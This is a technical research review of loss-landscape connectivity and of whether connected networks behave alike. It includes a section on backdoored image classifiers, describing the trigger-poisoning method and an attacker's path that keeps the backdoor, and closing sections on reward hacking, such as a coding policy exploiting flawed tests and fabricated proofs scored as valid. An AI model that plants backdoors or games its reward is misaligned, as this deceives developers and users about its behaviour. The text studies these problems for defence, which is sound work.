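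These measures are more useful once probe inputs have shown which solution is the loophole. If the loophole is the more efficient and stable solution, a developer should expect it to return when a temporary penalty ends. Adding new data that penalize the loophole is a more lasting remedy, provided the data stay in the training mix. If training favours the intended solution, occasional loophole behaviour may fade with ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a loophole may also earn a higher reward than the intended behaviour, in which case training directly favours it.

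Without probe inputs, choosing the solution that training favours could mean choosing a harmful one. A rule that picked the more efficient and stable of the models that Soligo and colleagues compared would choose the one that gives harmful answers on every subject.

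## Whether models joined by a low-loss path behave alike

The research on barriers supports, at most, the claim that two networks separated by a barrier use different mechanisms. Two networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

Suppose someone compares 100 pairs of trained networks. In 10 pairs, the two networks share a mechanism and have no barrier between them. In the other 90, the mechanisms differ, but only 20 of those pairs have a barrier. Every barrier separates networks with different mechanisms, so the first claim holds. But only 10 of the 80 pairs without a barrier share a mechanism, so finding no barrier raises the chance of a shared mechanism only from 10% to 12.5%.

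The missing number is how often networks with different mechanisms have a barrier between them. In this example, it is 22%. If it were 100%, the absence of a barrier would prove that two networks have the same mechanism.

Readers of this research do conflate the two claims. In the discussion under *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, the commenter who cited the barrier studies wrote that models share a basin "if and only if" they generalize alike. The conjecture by Lubana and colleagues makes only the first claim. But their summary table lists straight low-loss lines between networks with different mechanisms as absent, apart from some mainly theoretical exceptions, and captions in their appendix describe linearly connected networks as behaving identically on altered images. Those statements make the second claim, that connected models behave alike, which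 needs its own evidence.

The evidence also depends on the kind of path:

| Inference | Straight lines | Curved paths |
|---|---|---|
| No low-loss path, so the networks behave differently | Some support from BERT models and planted cues | Hard to test, because a failed search doesn't show that no path exists |
| Low-loss path, so the networks behave alike | Some support from fine-tuned image classifiers, but hand-built exceptions | Contradicted by experiments on trained networks |

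### Straight lines

The main evidence that linearly connected networks behave alike comes from the planted-cue experiments. Networks fine-tuned with small steps still relied on the cue, and no loss barrier separated them from the original networks. Lubana and colleagues found this on all three of their datasets.

However, each new network began as a copy of the old one, and small training steps kept it nearby. Nearly identical networks usually have little or no barrier between them and behave almost identically. These pairs therefore can't show whether the lack of a barrier helps predict similar behavior once we know the networks are close together. Networks that are far apart but have no barrier between them would be a better test.

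A smaller experiment in the same paper includes such pairs. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on artificial data in which two features each predicted the label. Predicting the label took a single threshold on the simple feature and several on the complex one. Two networks that relied on the complex feature and came from different random seeds could be joined by a straight low-loss path once their units were aligned, but networks that relied on different features could not. However, the features differed greatly in complexity, and the paper's theorem already predicts a barrier in that case.

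Well-connected networks can still behave differently. In Juneja and colleagues' study, the two BERT clusters differed by 20 points on HANS. This gap was 1.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 11 points. Two models in the same cluster could therefore easily differ by 10 points in their loophole rates.

The clearest exception is still the hand-built four-weight network, in which a zero-loss straight line joins a cow detector to a pasture detector.

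### Paths between backdoored networks

Trained networks provide much better evidence about curved paths. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied networks with a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that an attacker plants in the network during training. They added a small white block to a corner of 10% of the training images and relabeled those images as a single class. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image with the block to that class.

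The researchers trained two such networks on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 data and searched for a smooth curve between them, using the method of Garipov and colleagues. They used only clean images for the search, so the path's loss did not measure how networks responded to the trigger. They tested networks along the curve on 5,000 other images, with and without the trigger. The position $t$ runs from 0 at the first network to 1 at the second.

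| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Share of triggered images sent to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| First backdoored network ($t=0$) | 85% | 99.9% |
| Second backdoored network ($t=1$) | 87% | 98% |
| On the path at $t=0.1$, using 2,500 clean images | 88% | 1.1% |
| On the path at $t=0.1$, using 50 clean images | 63% | 2.5% |
| First network's usual alternative: fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images | 84% | 1.5% |

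With 2,500 clean images, the network at $t=0.1$ was slightly more accurate than either end, but the backdoor had almost disappeared. Most networks between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$ also resisted the trigger, although both ends responded to it. This is the same pattern as in the zero-loss path between two cow detectors that passes through a pasture detector, but here it occurred in trained networks.

The result also shows that connected networks can behave differently. The first network and the one at $t=0.1$ lie on the same low-loss curve, but one almost always follows the trigger and the other almost never does. Their weights are not very different, since the curve's formula makes the network at $t=0.1$ a weighted sum of 81% of the first network, 18% of the bend point and 1% of the second network.

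Over such a short stretch the curve is nearly straight. If the bend lies directly to one side of the midpoint, the curve strays from the straight line by less than 3% of the distance covered. The straight line between these two networks therefore probably has little or no clean-image barrier, which would make them a more realistic exception than the hand-built detectors. Confirming this inference would require measuring the loss along that line.

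The two networks are equally good only on data without the trigger. On the poisoned training set, the network at $t=0.1$ would have a high loss, because it no longer gives the false labels on the triggered images. A user who downloads a backdoored network and has only clean images could not measure this difference.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues also tested this defence against an attacker who expects it. The attacker trains a whole path of backdoored networks, including its two ends, on poisoned data and releases only the ends. Every network on the attacker's path followed the trigger more than 95% of the time. The researchers then joined the same two ends by a new path trained on 2,500 clean images. At $t=0.27$ on the new path, clean accuracy was 90% and the trigger worked only 3.8% of the time.

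So the same two networks can be joined by one path that keeps the backdoor and another that mostly removes it. Even if both end networks have been tested thoroughly, the existence of a low-loss path between them doesn't show how the networks along it behave.

Training on clean data, rather than connectivity, may account for most of the backdoor's removal, because fine-tuning the network on the same clean images worked about as well for this architecture. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the path worked better. With 250 clean images, the trigger still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning but only 4.3% of the time at the chosen point on the path, with 89% clean accuracy in both cases. The researchers reported a different point for some setups, such as $t=0.2$ here, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose that point by checking whether the backdoor is gone.

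In the same study, the researchers also measured the loss on test images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, along paths found with the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss stayed about flat along these paths, but the loss on the altered images rose between the ends. This happened even when both end networks had been trained to resist such changes, so the path between two robust networks passed through less robust ones.

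That rise depended partly on which path the search found. The researchers could find a robust path by including altered images in the search. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) later reported that aligning the units of two robust networks before searching for a curve greatly reduced the rise. As in the backdoor experiment, a change in behaviour halfway along a path may reflect the choice of path more than the networks at its ends.

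### Networks that memorize and networks that add

In the backdoor experiments, the researchers built the path. Training can also follow a low-loss path between networks that behave differently. In grokking, for example, a network fits its training data early and generalizes only much later.

Tian and colleagues reproduced this with a two-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 97, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 97. They trained it on a random half of the 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 96 and used the other half for validation. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 passes through the data, but validation accuracy rose only much later.

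The training loss continued to fall during this delay, from about 0.002 when training accuracy first reached 100% to about 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99%. The network went from failing on most sums outside the training set to getting nearly all of them right, without any lasting rise in training loss.

This is nearly a direct counterexample to the idea that connected networks behave alike. The memorizing network serves as the loophole solution, because it does as well as possible on the training sums by a rule that fails elsewhere, and ordinary training leads from it to the intended solution. The route is not quite a low-loss path as defined earlier, since training moves in separate steps and the loss spikes briefly along the way.

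The researchers also searched for paths between ten pairs of independently trained networks. Their method moves one network's weights towards the other's, one layer at a time, with further training along the way to keep the loss low. Along the paths, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, which means at most about 14 wrong answers in the full table of 9,409 sums.

The researchers measured the loss along these paths on the full table of sums, so any disagreement between the networks would have affected it. The paths join networks that can all add, so they don't show whether a network that has only memorized its training sums is connected to one that can add.

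If the average loss over all the sums in the table is at most 0.0015, the average over either half is at most about 0.003, because the summed loss on one half can't exceed the summed loss on the whole table. A low-loss path for the full table is therefore also a low-loss path for each half, with a threshold about twice as high. A low-loss path for the training half may not be one for the full table, because a network can have almost no loss on that half and a very high loss on the other.

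### When generalization never comes

Tian and colleagues then changed how they split the table, but kept the model, the training settings and the number of training sums the same. Since $a+b=b+a$, knowing the answer for (3, 5) gives the answer for (5, 3). With a random split, about half of the validation sums also appear in the training data in reverse order. The new split always kept both orders of a sum on the same side.

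With this split, validation accuracy remained low throughout training. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and different splits, and it stayed low every time. When they allowed more pairs to be separated, delayed generalization gradually returned. It was still incomplete when 70% of the pairs stayed together, but clear at 60%.

The researchers explain this by coverage, the share of distinct sums that appear in the training data either directly or as a mirror image. A random half of the table covers about 75% of the distinct sums. Keeping every mirrored pair together reduces coverage to 50%, about the same as a random split that puts only 30% of the table in the training set. The transition to generalization came between 64% and 70% coverage in ordinary random splits, and between 65% and 68% in the mirrored splits. This close match suggests that coverage predicts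 the outcome better than the number of training sums does.

Solutions that add correctly still exist under the new split, because a network trained on the full table also has a low loss on the new training half. The low-loss region for that half therefore contains both networks that generalize and networks that don't, but none of the ten runs reached one that generalizes. We can't tell from this experiment whether no low-loss path connects the two kinds or whether there is one that training did not follow.

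### What was measured and what rests on a conjecture

Tian and colleagues conjecture from the ten successful searches that all networks with a loss of at most 0.0015 on the full table form a single connected region. They acknowledge that the searches support this but do not prove it. Ten pairs are a small sample, and all the networks were trained the same way, so solutions that training rarely reaches could lie in separate regions.

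They go further and explain grokking as a mismatch between the low-loss regions of the training and validation halves. On this account, a network first enters the part of the training region that lies outside the validation region, where it memorizes, and later moves into the overlap between the two, where it generalizes.

Both parts exist whether or not the conjecture is true, because ordinary grokking runs pass through networks of both kinds. The conjecture concerns only the full table, so even a proof would show only that the networks in the overlap are connected to one another. The memorizing part could still contain pieces that are cut off from the overlap. The claim that a well-placed training run could always reach the overlap needs another assumption about those pieces.

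The researchers couldn't measure how closely the regions match, because that would require exploring a space with a huge number of dimensions, so they used two indirect tests on the harder task of computing $x^y$ modulo 1,997. In the first, they varied the learning rate and weight decay and counted how often training ended in memorization. As the range of numbers grew, memorization disappeared and some runs generalized without delay, though others failed to learn even the training data.

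In the second test, the researchers trained networks to do well on one half of the data and badly on the other. At each step they combined the two gradients to lower the loss on the first half and raise it on the second. With numbers below 97, the networks were almost perfect on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. With numbers up to 1,996, the networks failed on both halves. The researchers concede that this might be because the task had become too hard to learn, and not because the regions matched more closely.

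This second test is useful even if the larger theory is wrong, because it shows how easy it can be, when data are scarce, to build a network that fits the training data and fails nearly everywhere else. When the researchers doubled the model's layers, attention heads and width, they rarely saw immediate generalization on the addition task, while halving them made it more common. A low training loss therefore constrains a network's other answers less when the model is large relative to its data.

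### The dispute over basins

Grokking is also central to a dispute over whether networks in the same basin run the same algorithm. In *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, Mikhail Samin argues against the picture of a network that first settles in a memorizing basin and later moves to an adding one. His evidence is a finding by Neel Nanda and colleagues that the mechanism for real addition begins to form while the network still relies on memorization. They also showed that validation results improve sharply only once that mechanism is nearly correct.

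According to Samin, the slope at any point leads mostly towards better memorization but also slightly towards addition. Someone watching the loss would see only the first effect. He worries that a system's outputs could similarly come from an acceptable algorithm while a harmful one slowly forms inside it. He isn't sure this applies to large language models, which have far less spare capacity relative to their data.

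A commenter replied that Samin's evidence doesn't refute the basin picture, because a basin, strictly defined, holds only one algorithm. All the points in it must share the same internal steps, and the network's internal symmetries must transform each into the others. Whenever the network gains or loses a piece of circuitry, it moves to a different basin. On this view, a network that appears not to change between fitting its training data and generalizing is passing through dozens of basins within a largely connected region of zero loss.

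Samin and the commenter agree about almost everything that happens in the network. Both accept that the parts for addition build up gradually while the network still relies on memorization, and that the training loss barely shows this. But Samin uses "basin" for a valley visible in a plot of the loss, while the commenter uses it for a set of weights that implement one algorithm. "One basin, one algorithm" is therefore false in Samin's sense and true by definition in the commenter's.

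Neither sense matches the definition based on straight lines. The cow detectors $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0,0)$ share a basin in the commenter's sense, since flipping two signs turns one into the other, but a barrier separates them. The cow detector $(1,1,0,1)$ and the pasture detector $(0,1,1,1)$ have no barrier between them, but the commenter would put them in different basins because they run different algorithms.

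The strict definition therefore doesn't help us infer behaviour from a low loss, because we would have to know which algorithm each network runs before we could tell whether two networks share a basin in that sense.

One factual disagreement may remain. The commenter holds that adding a piece of circuitry changes a network's effective number of parameters, which determines how fast the volume of nearby low-loss solutions shrinks as the loss threshold falls. If so, a sensitive enough measurement of the loss surface might detect changes of algorithm that a plot would miss. Samin's evidence concerns only what is visible in the training loss, so it doesn't rule this out.

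Tian and colleagues caution that a network can show signs of a better algorithm without ever coming to rely on it. Networks that can add usually represent numbers with waves of a few frequencies, and researchers have used the growth of this pattern to track progress towards generalization. In the runs that never generalized, some frequencies also stood out, though much less clearly.

### How far a path should raise confidence

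How much a low-loss path should change one's mind depends on how often such paths occur between networks that behave differently. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{alike}\mid\text{path})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{path})}=\frac{P(\text{alike})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{alike})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{different})}$$

Searches for a curved low-loss path usually succeed whether or not the two networks behave alike, including when one relies on a planted cue and the other ignores it. Finding such a path should therefore barely change one's confidence that the networks behave alike.

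A straight path with no loss barrier can be stronger evidence that two networks behave alike than a curved low-loss path. Suppose we initially think two networks are equally likely to behave alike or differently, and 90% of pairs that behave alike have no barrier on the straight line between them. If only 10% of pairs that behave differently have no barrier, finding none raises the probability that the networks behave alike from 50% to 90%. If 60% of pairs that behave differently have no barrier, the probability rises only to 60%. These figures are illustrative, and the right ones will vary with the architecture, training method and behaviour in question.

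The planted-cue experiments suggest that a low-loss path between two models can be substantial evidence that they behave alike when an easy loophole competes with a much more complex intended rule. The evidence should be weaker for two fine-tuned copies of one network, because a barrier is already less likely between models that are so close. It should also be weaker for very wide networks if, as Entezari and colleagues conjecture, nearly all pairs become linearly connected once their units are aligned.

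A straight low-loss path is more informative about behaviour that shares weights with ordinary performance than about responses to a rare trigger. In the backdoor experiments, moving a short distance along the path removed the response to the trigger while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

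## Whether models separated by a barrier behave differently

The backdoor experiments showed that well-connected networks can behave differently. Networks that behave almost identically can also have large barriers between them.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds to sort elliptic curves, a family of equations, into two classes. Every pair of models agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves. Konda then measured accuracy at 21 points along the straight line between the weights of each of the 1,225 pairs. The lowest accuracy on each line averaged about 44%, slightly worse than guessing. Even on the best line, accuracy fell to 82%. On the worst line it fell to 11%, so the network at its lowest point separated the two classes fairly well but swapped their labels.

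The 50 models also seem to work alike internally, since attention in all of them concentrates on the prime-numbered positions of the input. Konda found a barrier between every pair of models, without first aligning their units. Because every pair had one, a barrier measured this way is no evidence that two of these models behave differently.

### Matching hidden units

*Git Re-Basin* describes three ways to reorder one network's units to match another's.

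- Activation matching pairs the units that respond most alike to the same data. A standard algorithm finds the best pairing for each layer separately.
- Weight matching uses no data. It pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbours, so the method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.
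- Learned matching searches for the order that gives the lowest loss halfway along the line. It gave the best results, but only by a small margin and at a much higher computing cost.

On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67% but didn't remove it. That could mean that no better ordering of the units exists, or that the search missed one. A ResNet-50 has about $10^{55109}$ possible orderings, so failing to find a better one is only weak evidence that none exists.

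A search can miss a connection that exists. *Git Re-Basin* couldn't connect networks early in training, but it reports that Benzing and colleagues connected networks at initialization, using a neuron ordering found at the end of training.

Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating this list and adjusting the weights around it to compensate doesn't change the network's function. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, included these rotations when they aligned small, independently trained models. The table gives the barrier in test loss for image classifiers (ViTs) and GPT-2-style language models.

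| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Weight matching in this study also used rotations, but less accurate ones. It left a barrier of 0.36 between the CIFAR-10 models, which a slightly different rotation removes completely. A better search may or may not remove the remaining barrier of 0.41 for GPT-2.

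### Symmetries that hold only on familiar inputs

An alignment can also be too permissive. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to a network that preserve its outputs on the inputs it normally receives but may alter them on other inputs. For example, a unit without access to one pixel may be able to infer that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. On ordinary photographs, it can then do the same job as a unit that reads the pixel directly, but it may not on unusual images.

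In the four-weight cow detector, exchanging $(a,b)$ with $(c,d)$ leaves every output on the original training photographs unchanged. If we accepted this exchange as an alignment, it would turn the pasture detector $(0,0,1,1)$ into the cow detector $(1,1,0,0)$. The barrier of 0.25 between them would disappear, along with the difference in behaviour we wanted to detect.

Reordering units preserves the function on every input. The "soft" matching that Theus and colleagues also tried pairs a unit with a blend of several others and preserves the function only approximately. Anyone using such a method should compare the model's answers before and after alignment, including on probe inputs.

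### Width and confidence

Barriers between ordinary networks may also reflect their width. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that widening networks can be enough to connect them, without reordering their neurons. Researchers had assumed that width helped because it gave more possible neuron orders to choose from.

The experiments measured the barrier halfway between pairs of independently trained networks, with and without weight matching. The fully connected networks and VGG-11 were 16 times their usual width, and ResNet-20 was 32 times.

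| Network and data | Accuracy lost, unaligned | Accuracy lost, aligned | Loss barrier, unaligned | Loss barrier, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 points | 0.0 points | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 0.087 | 0.173 |

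Alignment increased the average barrier in three of the four cases, although the results varied a lot between pairs. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also did little harm. The datasets are simple, and few people train networks this wide, so alignment may still be needed at normal widths.

The loss barriers in the table are small only because Ito and colleagues first corrected the networks' confidence. They multiplied the networks' class scores by a constant, which changes the probabilities computed from those scores, and therefore the loss, but not which class scores highest. They chose the constant on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. Without the correction, a substantial loss barrier remained even where accuracy had recovered.

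Their explanation is that each layer of the halfway network produces a shrunken sum of the two original layers' outputs:

$$f_\ell\Big(x;\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big)\approx\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{\ell}\big(f_\ell(x;\theta_a)+f_\ell(x;\theta_b)\big)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. After four layers, the halfway network's scores are one eighth of the average of the two original networks' scores. Suppose there are two classes, and both original networks score the right one 8 points higher than the wrong one, giving it a probability of 99.97%. The halfway network scores it only 1 point higher, giving it a probability of 73%. The loss rises from almost zero to 0.31, even though the halfway network gives the same answers as the originals.

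This pattern can arise when each network's layers barely respond to the other network's signals. The network halfway between them then runs both side by side. Ito and colleagues link this to weights that use only a few of the available directions, which weight decay encourages. When they weakened weight decay, both the pattern and the connectivity broke down.

This explanation doesn't require the two networks to rely on the same features. A cow detector and a pasture detector might also run side by side in a wide enough network, although the study didn't test such a pair. Width could therefore remove barriers even between networks that behave differently.

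### Paths around the barrier

Curved paths can often avoid a barrier, and recent search methods find them more reliably. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer-by-layer search like the one used on the addition networks. After each small move towards the target network, the search rescales the weights, because averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller. It then trains the network briefly and rescales the weights again.

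The search usually processes the layers in the order data pass through them. It found low-loss paths between independently trained networks of many designs, including a compact transformer, without reordering any units. The highest training loss on a path between two ResNet-18s was 0.006. A second procedure moves weights towards zero, which helps join networks whose weights differ in scale because they were trained with different settings.

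Older searches for low-loss paths were less reliable. Tian and colleagues ran the method of Draxler and colleagues four times, and the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. A trained network has a loss of about 0.01 and an untrained one about 2.3, so none of the four paths stayed at low loss. Tian and colleagues also report that a bug in the original code of Garipov and colleagues restricted its tests to networks that were already close together. If they are right, the 2018 evidence for curved low-loss paths between fully independent networks is weaker than it looked. The tested networks still weren't trivially connected, because the straight line between two of them crossed a large barrier.

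Yao and colleagues used a version of this search to join one pair of their image generators and one pair of their picture-caption models. Some layers stopped slightly short of the target network, so a complete path would also need low loss over the remaining distance. The search failed to keep the loss low when they used plain SGD instead of Adam.

So a barrier on the straight line between two networks rarely means that they lie in separate regions. But it could still indicate different mechanisms, because Lubana and colleagues' conjecture concerns only straight lines.

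### Errors in measuring the line

Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity using a stored average and variance. Averaging two networks' stored values gives the wrong values for a network whose weights lie between theirs. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) therefore recomputes these values at every point on a path by running 100 batches of clean training data through the network.

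A related problem can affect networks without stored values. In the first layer, before the nonlinear step, an averaged unit's signal is the average of the two original signals. If both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.4, the average has a variance of 0.7. The signal can weaken further in later layers. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) warns that this weakening can be drastic when one simply interpolates the weights. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), Jordan and colleagues found that it can remain after alignment and proposed rescaling the signal to repair it.

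These corrections change the networks between the two original models, but not the models themselves. If a barrier disappears after correction, it came from the strength of the signals, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the models use different features.

Measuring the loss at only a few points between two models can miss the highest value, so it can make a barrier look too small but can't create a false one. Noise can create a false barrier, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Using the same large set of examples at every point reduces this risk.

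The loss doesn't always climb steadily towards the middle. Kiss and colleagues found that accuracy briefly improves near the ends of the line between aligned networks. Across 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times the usual width, moving 10% of the way from one network towards the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Without alignment, the same move lowered it by 0.07 points.

The cause of the gain is unknown. Moving in a random direction had almost no effect, and adding noise to the outputs didn't reproduce the gain. The improved network also didn't simply copy the other network's answers, because on the images it newly got right, it agreed with the other network barely more often than with an unrelated third one.

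The loss also dips, from about 0.235 to 0.222 when the mixing weight is chosen on separate images. The ordinary barrier compares the highest loss with the loss at the ends, so it leaves out the rise from the bottom of this dip, which the convexity gap would include. The effect is too small to account for barriers as large as those between unaligned transformers.

### What a remaining barrier shows

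If a barrier remains after a complete search for alignments, the conjecture implies that the two networks have different mechanisms. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to find two networks with the same mechanism and show that no symmetry removes the barrier between them.

Whether that is possible depends on what counts as a symmetry. If only reordering counts, the two sign-flipped cow detectors are already a counterexample to the conjecture, because reordering can't remove the barrier between them. If every function-preserving change to the weights counts, two networks that compute the same function can't be a counterexample, because some allowed change always turns one into a copy of the other. A fair test therefore has to fix the list of symmetries in advance.

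Refuting the conjecture also requires networks small enough to test every alignment. A network with one hidden layer of five tanh units, whose outputs change sign when their inputs do, has 120 possible orderings of the units and 32 choices of sign, or 3,840 alignments. Researchers could train many such networks, use altered inputs to find pairs with the same mechanism, and try every alignment. If such a pair still had a barrier under all 3,840, it would refute the conjecture for that kind of network.

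The conjecture may well fail this test, because barriers between narrow networks are especially hard to remove. A version limited to wide networks could still hold. But in very wide networks, the barriers might disappear for nearly all pairs, and the conjecture would then be true but of little use, because there would be almost no barriers left to interpret.

As with a low-loss path, the evidence from a barrier depends on how common barriers are among pairs of models that behave alike and among pairs that behave differently. If barriers remain after alignment equally often in both groups, finding one is no evidence that two models behave differently.

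Pairs of models that differ only in their random seed and behave alike on the available tests can serve as controls. They can be used to estimate roughly how often a barrier separates models that behave alike. The BERT clusters were informative partly because pairs within each cluster served as controls.

The controls need the same training settings as the pair in question. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, compared CIFAR-100 networks with accuracies of about 75%. Averaging two of them typically raised accuracy by 1.2 points when they were trained at a learning rate of 0.2, but by only 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01. This suggests that training settings affect how well networks combine even when their accuracy is similar, although the study measured the gain from averaging, not the barrier.

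### Checking a reported barrier

Someone who has found a barrier between two models can work through these checks in order:

1. Measure the line again with corrected normalization statistics, and plot accuracy as well as loss. If only the loss gets worse, correct the confidence before treating the rise as a barrier.
2. Align the models using all the known exact symmetries of their architecture, and try more than one matching method. Make sure that alignment hasn't changed either model's answers on unusual inputs.
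3. Measure the barrier between several control pairs of the same width, with the same training settings and alignment method. If their barriers are just as high, this one is no evidence of a difference in behaviour.
4. If it is clearly higher, look for inputs on which the two models disagree, starting with any cue that could have predicted the right answer in training. Then compare their answers with what the designers want, since both models may be using a loophole.

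## Loopholes that earn more reward than the intended solution

Comparing loss barriers makes most sense when two networks do about equally well on the same fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the data isn't fixed, because the network trains on answers it produces itself. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The two networks also may not do equally well, because the reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and a loophole can earn more of it than the intended solution.

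### A training distribution that moves

Researchers call a network trained this way a policy, $\pi_\theta$. Its objective is the average proxy reward for its own behaviour:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a fixed collection $P$, $y$ is the policy's answer and $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward. The parameters $\theta$ affect the supervised loss only through the errors on a fixed list of examples, but in $J$ they also determine which answers get a score. In longer tasks, the policy's early actions also determine what it sees next. For example, a coding policy that opens the test file takes its later actions with the expected outputs in view, while another policy might never see them.

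Here $-J$ serves as the training loss, so a low-loss path is a path of high reward. The label-swap argument still applies, so nothing computed from $J$ can show which behaviour the designers wanted.

But $J$ covers more than the supervised loss did because, across all possible parameters, it includes the reward for every answer that some policy could give to the training prompts, even loopholes. In practice, training estimates $J$ from a limited sample of the current policy's answers, and that sample may miss a loophole.

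### A loophole the policy rarely tries

Suppose a policy has one parameter $w$ and two ways to handle a coding task. With probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ it exploits a flaw in the tests, which always earns 1. Otherwise it writes real code, which passes 70% of the time and so earns 0.7 on average. Then

$$J=0.7+0.3\,p,\qquad \frac{dJ}{dw}=0.3\,p(1-p)$$

If the policy uses the loophole once in a million answers, the slope is 0.0000003. At $p=\tfrac12$ it is 0.075, which is 250,000 times steeper, although the loophole earns the same reward in both cases. In a training run of 100,000 answers at the lower rate, the policy has a 90% chance of never using the loophole. The recorded rewards would then be the same even if the loophole earned nothing.

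Hacking spreads quickly once the policy uses the loophole more often. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, a policy that starts at $p=1\%$ reaches 50% after about 360 units of training time, while a policy that starts at one in a million takes about 3.3 million units.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider the reward variance, which measures how much the proxy reward differs among the answers a policy is likely to give. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

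$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. (The two-action policy is slower still, since its time grows in proportion to the inverse of the variance.) They also show, for a simplified kind of policy, that one reward model can produce a flat surface for one language model and a steep one for another.

A flat surface doesn't mean that the policy has reached the best available reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) found that three of a benchmark's seven datasets contained many prompts on which the reward hardly varied under a pretrained model, even though the average reward on those prompts still had room to improve.

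### What a path, a barrier or a slope would mean

The meaning of the reward surface depends on whether the policy uses the loophole in training and, if so, what it earns.

| Loophole | Flat path to it | Dip in reward on the way | Slope towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used in training | No evidence about the loophole | The change also disrupts ordinary work | Some other behaviour earns more, and the loophole comes along with it |
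| Used, and earns the same | Something other than reward decides between them | Mixtures of the two behaviours earn less than either | Only local, since the two ends earn the same |
| Used, and earns more | Impossible, because the reward has to rise | Partial hacking earns less than honest work | Training pushes towards the loophole |

A loophole may go unused because it needs a situation that the training prompts never produce. The true $J$ then contains no information about it, and sampling more answers wouldn't reveal it. In other cases, the training prompts allow the loophole but the policy hasn't tried it, and a slope may appear as soon as it does.

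Policies can act quite differently outside training. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a continuum of policies in parameter space that react differently when the training environment changes, so that one of them may suit a new environment. Such a range of policies could also include some that exploit loopholes.

The loophole and the intended behaviour may also earn different rewards in only a small share of training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains policies on game levels in which a proxy goal usually coincides with the true one. If the goals conflict in 1% of levels, and the loophole earns one point less in each of those, it lowers the average reward by only 0.01 points. The method therefore has an adversary choose levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible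 result. In most cases the adversary picked conflicting levels disproportionately often. In one game, Cheese in the Corner, every training method of this type produced policies that avoided the proxy goal when the goals conflicted in only 1% of the underlying levels. Designers can therefore change the training distribution as well.

### Loopholes that earn the same

Ties arise because a score discards most of what distinguishes one answer from another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed evaluator. A flat path could join a policy that writes proofs to one that fabricates them. This difference would be visible in the training transcripts, so finding it wouldn't require the unusual prompts needed to find an unused loophole.

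A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers score the same, the reward produces no update. Other influences, such as a penalty on long answers or on departing from the original model, can then determine what the model learns.

A loophole can earn the same reward as the intended solution on some prompts and more on others. A policy that always solves easy tasks gains nothing by hacking them, but on hard tasks the same hack may earn more reward than attempting the intended solution. Which prompts fall into each group changes as the policy gets better at the intended task.

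### Loopholes that earn more

When the loophole earns more reward than the intended solution, the barrier formula used so far can give a positive barrier even if the reward never drops along the path. Suppose $w$ moves in a straight line from −5 to 5 in the two-action example. The reward rises all the way, from just above 0.70 to just below 1, but it rises slowly at first and lags behind the weighted average of the two end values, so the formula gives a barrier of 0.055. A better test for a real obstacle is whether the reward falls below that of the intended solution.

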